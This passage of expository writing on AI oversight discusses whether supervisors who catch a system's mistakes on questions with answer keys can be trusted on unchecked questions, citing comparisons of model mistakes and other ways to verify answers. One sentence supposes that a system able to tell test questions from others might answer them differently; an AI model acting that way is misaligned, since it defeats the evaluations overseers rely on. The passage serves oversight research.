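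There are several reasons to doubt the assumption. Questions with trusted answer keys are the ones people have managed to settle. Burns and colleagues worried that a future model, having learned from so much human writing, might imitate human mistakes more readily than their student models imitated a small model's mistakes. A system that could tell the test questions from the others might answer them differently. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. On the other hand, they found only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions.

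Researchers can test part of the assumption by repeating the experiment with an increasingly wide gap between supervisor and system. If the supervisor keeps catching the same proportion of mistakes, it is more reasonable to expect the same when the gap widens again. But the experiment can only measure this on questions that somebody can mark.

Some answers can be checked in other ways that don't need a judge smarter than the system and are unlikely to share its mistakes. Testers can record a supervisor's verdict on a forecast and score the verdict once the outcome is known, a chemist can make a compound that a model predicts will be stable, and a proof checker can verify steps that no person could follow. These checks can't help with advice whose effects nobody will be able to separate from everything else that happened, so there we would be relying on the assumption alone.
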